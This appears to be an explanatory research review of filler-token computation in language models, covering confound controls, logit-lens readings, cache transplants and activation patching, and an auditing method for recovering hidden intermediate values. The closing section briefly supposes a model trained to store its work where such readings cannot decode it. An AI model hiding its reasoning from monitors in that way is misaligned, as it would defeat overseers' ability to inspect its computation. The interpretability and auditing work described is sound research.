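Filler could still have raised the score by weakening a preference for one of the option letters, since such a preference can cause many wrong answers. For example, a model might have the information to answer 60% of the questions and give the correct letter an extra 1 point on those, but give the letter A an extra 1.5 points on every question. It would always answer A and be right about 25% of the time. If filler halved the preference for A, the model would correctly answer that 60% and about a quarter of the rest, raising its score to about 70% with no more information than before.

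Real preferences for a letter are rarely this strong, and the paper doesn't show that SmolLM2 had one. The researchers could check by counting how often the model chose each letter with and without filler, or by shuffling the options.

The other evidence does not settle whether the accuracy changes come from extra computation. The prompts for the mathematics tests included written rationales along with the problems, so the model could largely take the answer from the text. Llama 3.1's scores on MATH-500 fell with a little filler and rose with 256 tokens, while its scores on GSM8K rose at first and then declined. This looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than computation that grows steadily with the amount of filler.

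The researchers also looked at where the filler attends. In one question about the enzyme creatine kinase, some of the spaces given to Gemma 3 as filler attended strongly to the word "kinase" and later to the correct option, so they were taking in information from the question. But the researchers picked this example because Gemma 3 got it right only with filler, and attention to a word does not show that the model used that information.

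### Controls

No single control rules out all of these causes, but several controls are easy to run. The table lists the result expected from each control if the accuracy gain from filler tokens comes from work on the question.

| Control | Cause it tests for | Result if the gain comes from work on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same filler before the question | A general cue, or a shift in activations | The gain disappears |
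| Block the filler from attending to the question | Any effect of filler that does not depend on the question | The gain disappears |
| Leave out the filler but number later positions as if it were there | Greater distance | No gain appears |
| Replace the filler's stored keys and values with those from another question | Any effect of filler that does not depend on the question | The gain disappears |
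| Count unreadable replies and how often the model picks each option | Changed format, or a preference for one letter | Neither explains the gain |
| Keep the instructions and the number of solved examples the same | A different prompt | The gain remains |
| Choose the filler and its length on separate questions | Picking the best result | The gain remains |

Placing the filler before the question is the only attention control that works on closed models. It cannot rule out distance as the cause of a gain. Filler in that position adds no distance between the question and the answer, so a gain that came purely from greater distance would also disappear. Adjusting the position numbers tests for distance directly, though Liu's results show that a gap in the numbering can itself harm performance.

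Differences in instructions may also affect accuracy, though they are often overlooked. Brauer and colleagues changed the system prompt to state the type and number of filler tokens in each condition. Removing such a sentence made little difference to Opus 4.5, but that may not hold for other models.

All of these disturbances can also hide a real gain. When Shi and colleagues put slashes at the end of the input instead of before the question, accuracy on both tests fell to zero because the model kept writing slashes instead of answering. A researcher who recorded only the scores might conclude that the model cannot use filler, although the test did not measure that.

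Smaller losses are harder to notice because a gain can cancel them. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right when it answers immediately. An unfamiliar row of dots lowers its accuracy by 6 points, and computation at the dots raises it by 6. The usual comparison would show 50% with and without dots, and the gain would be missed. Comparing ordinary dots with dots that are blocked from attending to the question would reveal it, since the model would score 50% with the first and 44% with the second. For Qwen3-235B without solved examples, that difference was 0.2 points, which gives little reason to suspect a hidden gain. Nobody ran this comparison on the models of 2022 and 2023, so some of their flat scores could combine a gain and a loss.

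## What the filler positions contain

Anyone with a model's weights can read the vectors it computes at each filler position and change them to see whether the answer changes. Brauer and colleagues did both with DeepSeek V3. They found intermediate results of the calculation at the filler positions and showed that the answer depends on these results. Baherwani and colleagues used related methods on Qwen3-235B, with less clear results.

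### Where the attention goes

Brauer and colleagues measured DeepSeek V3's attention on 100 questions that add a number to one fact, such as silicon's atomic number plus 62. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the attention from the position where the answer begins goes to the system prompt and the solved examples. At layer 40, adding filler cuts the question's share from 15.8% to 3–4%. The filler itself receives 13% when it is ten dots long and 18% when it is 100 dots long.

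Ten dots therefore receive about as much attention as the question loses, and another 90 add only 5 percentage points. The dots give 5% to 12% of their own attention to the question in the middle layers. At layer 40, the later dots also give about a fifth of theirs to earlier dots. So information can travel from the question through the dots to the answer.

Attention weights show that this route exists, but not what information, if any, it carries, because language models often give surplus attention to tokens that contribute nothing useful.

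### Reading a number from a dot

The logit lens takes the vector from any layer and converts it into token scores, which the model itself does only after the last one. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on methods of this kind, gives the formula:

LogitLens(*h*) = *W* · norm(*h*)

Here *h* is the residual stream at one position after one layer, norm rescales it, and *W* is the matrix that produces one score for each token. If "74" scores highest at a dot, the vector there already points towards the output "74", even though the text shows only a dot. This method can work before the last layer because every layer adds to the same vector, but the readings are coarse, and unreliable in early layers.

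Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to sums of two atomic numbers. For tungsten plus carbon, the intermediate values are 74 and 6, and the answer is 80. They recorded how often the highest-scoring number at each layer and position equaled each of these values. The table shows where each value was clearest in DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, on the 244 of 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly.

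| Value | Clearest position | Layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First element's number | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second element's number | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first atomic number appears early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. The 88.5% for the sum is unsurprising, because the model answered all these questions correctly and was about to write the sum. The two atomic numbers are more informative, because the model never writes them. When the model answers the same kind of question without filler, the sum is again clear at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers are fainter and don't appear at separate positions.

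The first number is clearest at the label before the dots. The label counts as filler here because it is the same for every question. But it is also an ordinary word followed by a colon, and models may have learned to store information at such places in ordinary text, as they do at commas.

The same general pattern appeared in Kimi K2, with counting instead of dots, and with 50 dots instead of ten. It also appeared in Kimi K2.5, so reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought doesn't seem to change it.

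When DeepSeek V3 gets a sum wrong, both atomic numbers often still appear in the readings from the filler positions, but the correct sum rarely does. With readings pooled from all filler positions and the upper half of the layers, the correct sum was among the two highest-ranked numbers for 21.7% of the questions the model got right and 2.0% of those it got wrong. Both atomic numbers were in the top two for 34% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The share is higher for wrong answers because the sum takes one of the two places less often.

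Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, since a model with the correct sum in its last layers would usually have written it. The model may also have added the numbers and got 81 instead of 80, which a search for the exact sum would miss. But finding both atomic numbers makes it unlikely that the model failed to recall them.

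Recall fails on some other questions. When the models had to give the last letter of a capital city's name, the name was among the top two words for 58% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%.

### One pass, spread over more positions

The equation problems have longer chains of intermediate values. In the earlier example (ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79), the values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164. Brauer and colleagues mapped where these values appear in DeepSeek V3, using 500 problems with immediate answers, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written reasoning.

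When the model answers immediately, the values all appear at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and the result in higher ones. With dots, the values appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but are spread across many positions. With chain-of-thought, each value appears just before the model writes it.

The model's computation over dots therefore looks like the one it uses to answer immediately, with more positions available. This fits the limit on serial depth, because each step still uses up layers. The researchers caution that they compared the two visually and on a single task, which does not prove that the model uses different algorithms with dots and with written steps.

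A model trained on filler may work differently from DeepSeek V3, which had no known training of this kind. *Understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, an online post, examines a 34-million-parameter model trained on 3SUM with filler in place of the written steps. Its analysis suggests that the original steps still appear among the tokens the model ranks below the filler. In DeepSeek V3, the layout of values resembles that of its immediate answers more than that of a written solution.

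### Moving the dots' contents to another question

The logit lens can pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Brauer and colleagues took the dots' cached keys and values from DeepSeek V3's run on one question (the donor) and inserted them into its run on another (the target).

The target and donor questions contained the same number and differed only in the fact to be recalled. For example, the target might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the donor for the atomic number of iron plus 62, which is 88. If the dots contain no information about the question, transplanting them from the donor to the target should not make the model more likely to answer 88.

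The experiment used 500 question pairs and 100 dots of filler. The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the model's list of possible next tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of pairs where it had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong. The effect also appeared with counting as filler and with as few as ten dots, and it grew with the amount of filler.

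After the transplant, the target question is still in the prompt with its own keys and values, and the answer position still gives it some attention. The model therefore has conflicting information about which fact to use, so a 13% swap rate doesn't mean that the dots matter little.

Transplants also change the answer when the hidden value comes from calculation instead of memory. The equation experiment used 409 pairs with the same final arithmetic but different values for the variable in the question. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of pairs, but it became the donor's answer in only 6.4%.

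Most of the changed answers were therefore some other number. Those changes could be damage, since the transplanted vectors don't match the rest of the prompt. But damage alone wouldn't explain why one particular number, out of hundreds, moved up by more than 200 places.

### Moving only one number

For sums of two atomic numbers, Brauer and colleagues tested whether the positions where the lens finds a number are the ones that matter. They used 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions, and they paired questions that shared one element. Tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon would be one such pair.

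A position counted as holding the first number if that number was the highest-scoring one there, in at least one layer, for more than 15% of questions. Twelve positions passed this test for the first number and 16 for the second. The researchers then transplanted either all the filler positions, only those holding the number that differed, or only the rest.

| Number that differs | Positions transplanted | Rise in rank of the donor's answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
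|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 that hold it | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 that hold it | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

Transplanting only the 12 positions that hold the first number produces 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. This is the best evidence that the lens finds values the model uses, because the lens readings predicted which transplants would work. Damage to the cache is also an unlikely explanation, since transplanting the other 41 positions disturbs more of the cache but hardly transfers the donor's answer.

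Each number is still spread over several positions. Stricter thresholds of 20% and 30% left fewer positions to transplant, and the effect was less concentrated in those positions.

### Patching and probing Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues asked why some kinds of filler help Qwen more than others. They used the task of counting the variables in a piece of code, on which animal names raise accuracy a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. In a run with Fibonacci numbers as filler, they replaced the residual stream at all the filler positions with vectors from a run with animal names. This is called activation patching. They made the replacement at one layer at a time and measured how much of the difference in accuracy it recovered:

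recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

| Patched layer (of 94) | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

The researchers conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. The 0.95 at layer 0 is weak support for this, because patching there has nearly the same effect as putting animal names in the prompt. The decline at later layers is more informative. After a patch at layer 50, the answer position can read the new vectors only in later layers, and about half the benefit remains. After a patch at layer 70, none remains, so the answer position must have read whatever helps it by that layer.

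This doesn't conflict with the lens readings from DeepSeek V3, in which the atomic numbers were clearest around layer 50 of 61. An early patch changes everything the later layers compute from it. Baherwani and colleagues similarly note that early vectors may influence a later calculation without containing any of its results.

Patching a single position recovered almost nothing, so the benefit is spread across the filler. The order of the filler also matters. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain from animal names alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. One possible reason is that filler tokens can attend to earlier filler but not to later filler, so the animal names can help the Fibonacci numbers only if they come first.

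The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors at the filler positions. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. All the published scores are multiples of 1/150, which suggests the researchers tested each probe on 150 questions. If so, the 14-point lead of animal names over no filler is about 2.5 standard errors. The lead appears at every listed layer from 15 up, although those results are not independent.

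A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as the researchers acknowledge. The patches compare two kinds of filler, so they don't show whether the helpful vectors are specific to the question. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 do show this, because they keep the filler the same and change only the question. Question-specific work may matter less in Qwen. On multiplication without solved examples, Qwen still gained from filler that could not attend to the question.

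### Decoding the values without knowing the answer

To use the lens maps, a researcher must know which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a method for an auditor who doesn't know. It applies the lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60, subtracts each token's average probability across questions, adds up what is left and lists the 50 highest-ranked tokens. Another language model, the judge, then guesses the hidden values from this list without seeing the question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the top two guesses contained the hidden values for 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the values were the top two tokens of the right type in 35% to 85% of cases. The judge helped most with DeepSeek V3's sums, where it raised recovery from 35% to 82% by using words in the list. One list contained "93" and "5" along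 with "Neptune", "Np" and the Chinese word for boron, which point to neptunium and boron. Recovery fell to 36% when the researchers removed everything except numbers, and to 39% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. The judge could therefore sometimes infer both numbers from the words alone. On the equations, which use made-up variable names, the judge added almost nothing to the 82% recovered without it.

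### Extra work, or the usual work in a new place?

In 2023, a reader of *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* suggested swapping the activations at filler positions between questions to see whether performance fell. Sachan replied that a fall would not prove that the model had done extra computation, because it could copy the relevant details of the problem into the filler positions and do the same work there that it would otherwise do elsewhere.

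The transplants don't rule this out. They show that the answer depends on the dots when the dots are present, but not how well the model would do without them. When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers, for example, the lens often detects both in the filler, yet filler raises accuracy on these questions by only 3 points.

The equations give some evidence against simple copying. The researchers checked which values were among the top five numbers in the pooled readings from DeepSeek V3. The middle column uses the example above.

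| Value | In the example | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Number given in the prompt | 51 | 22% |
| First product | 102 | 42% |
| Variable in the question | 81 | 95% |
| Second product | 243 | 86% |
| Answer | 164 | 65% |

Most of what the lens detects in the dots is the result of calculation. The given number is the hardest to find, though it should be among the easiest if the model were only copying the problem into the dots. The model could have worked out 81 while reading the definition of da and copied it into the dots later. But the instruction to multiply da by 3 comes only in the question at the end, so the model must have calculated 243 in the last few tokens of the question or after them.

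The accuracy scores are also hard to explain by copying alone. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on the equations by 30 points, but filler before the question brought no gain. Moving the same work to new positions should not produce more right answers, so the most plausible explanation is that the extra positions let the model complete calculations it would otherwise get wrong.

Nobody has tested this link directly. One test would be to stop DeepSeek V3's dots from attending to the question. If the model only moves its usual computation to the dots, accuracy should fall below that of immediate answers, because the model would lose computation it normally does elsewhere. If the computation at the dots is additional, accuracy should fall back to about that of immediate answers.

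Cai and colleagues ran a comparable test on a model that they had modified to carry an internal state from each token to the next and had trained with filler. Its accuracy rose by 10.3 points with 1,024 filler tokens. When they set the carried state to zero at the filler positions, this gain disappeared and accuracy fell to 1.4 points below that of immediate answers. The result may not apply to DeepSeek V3, because a carried state allows serial computation across tokens, which dots in an ordinary transformer do not.

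### Few models and simple tasks

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, so they could check the readings. The logit lens can't detect computation that happens in attention patterns, or information in directions that don't correspond to any token. It might also miss a plan or intention that no single word expresses. None of the models had an incentive to hide its work, but a model trained to evade this kind of reading might store its results in a form that the lens can't decode.

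The researchers ran most of these analyses on models compressed to fit on three or four GPUs, with most weights stored in four bits each. They repeated the lens analysis of DeepSeek V3's sums at the eight-bit precision of the original release. All three values were about as easy to find, though the second number was clearest four positions later. With a different lens, which estimates how a change at one layer would affect the last layer, each value was clearest at the same layer and position. The researchers did not repeat the transplants at the higher precision.

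The transplant results all come from DeepSeek V3, but a commenter on Redwood Research's blog reported finding no statistically significant gain from filler with that model. The difference may come from the tasks or prompts, since DeepSeek V3's gains ranged from 3 to 30 points even within one paper.

These methods, like attention masks, require access to a model's internals, so only the developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT could check what those models' filler positions contain.
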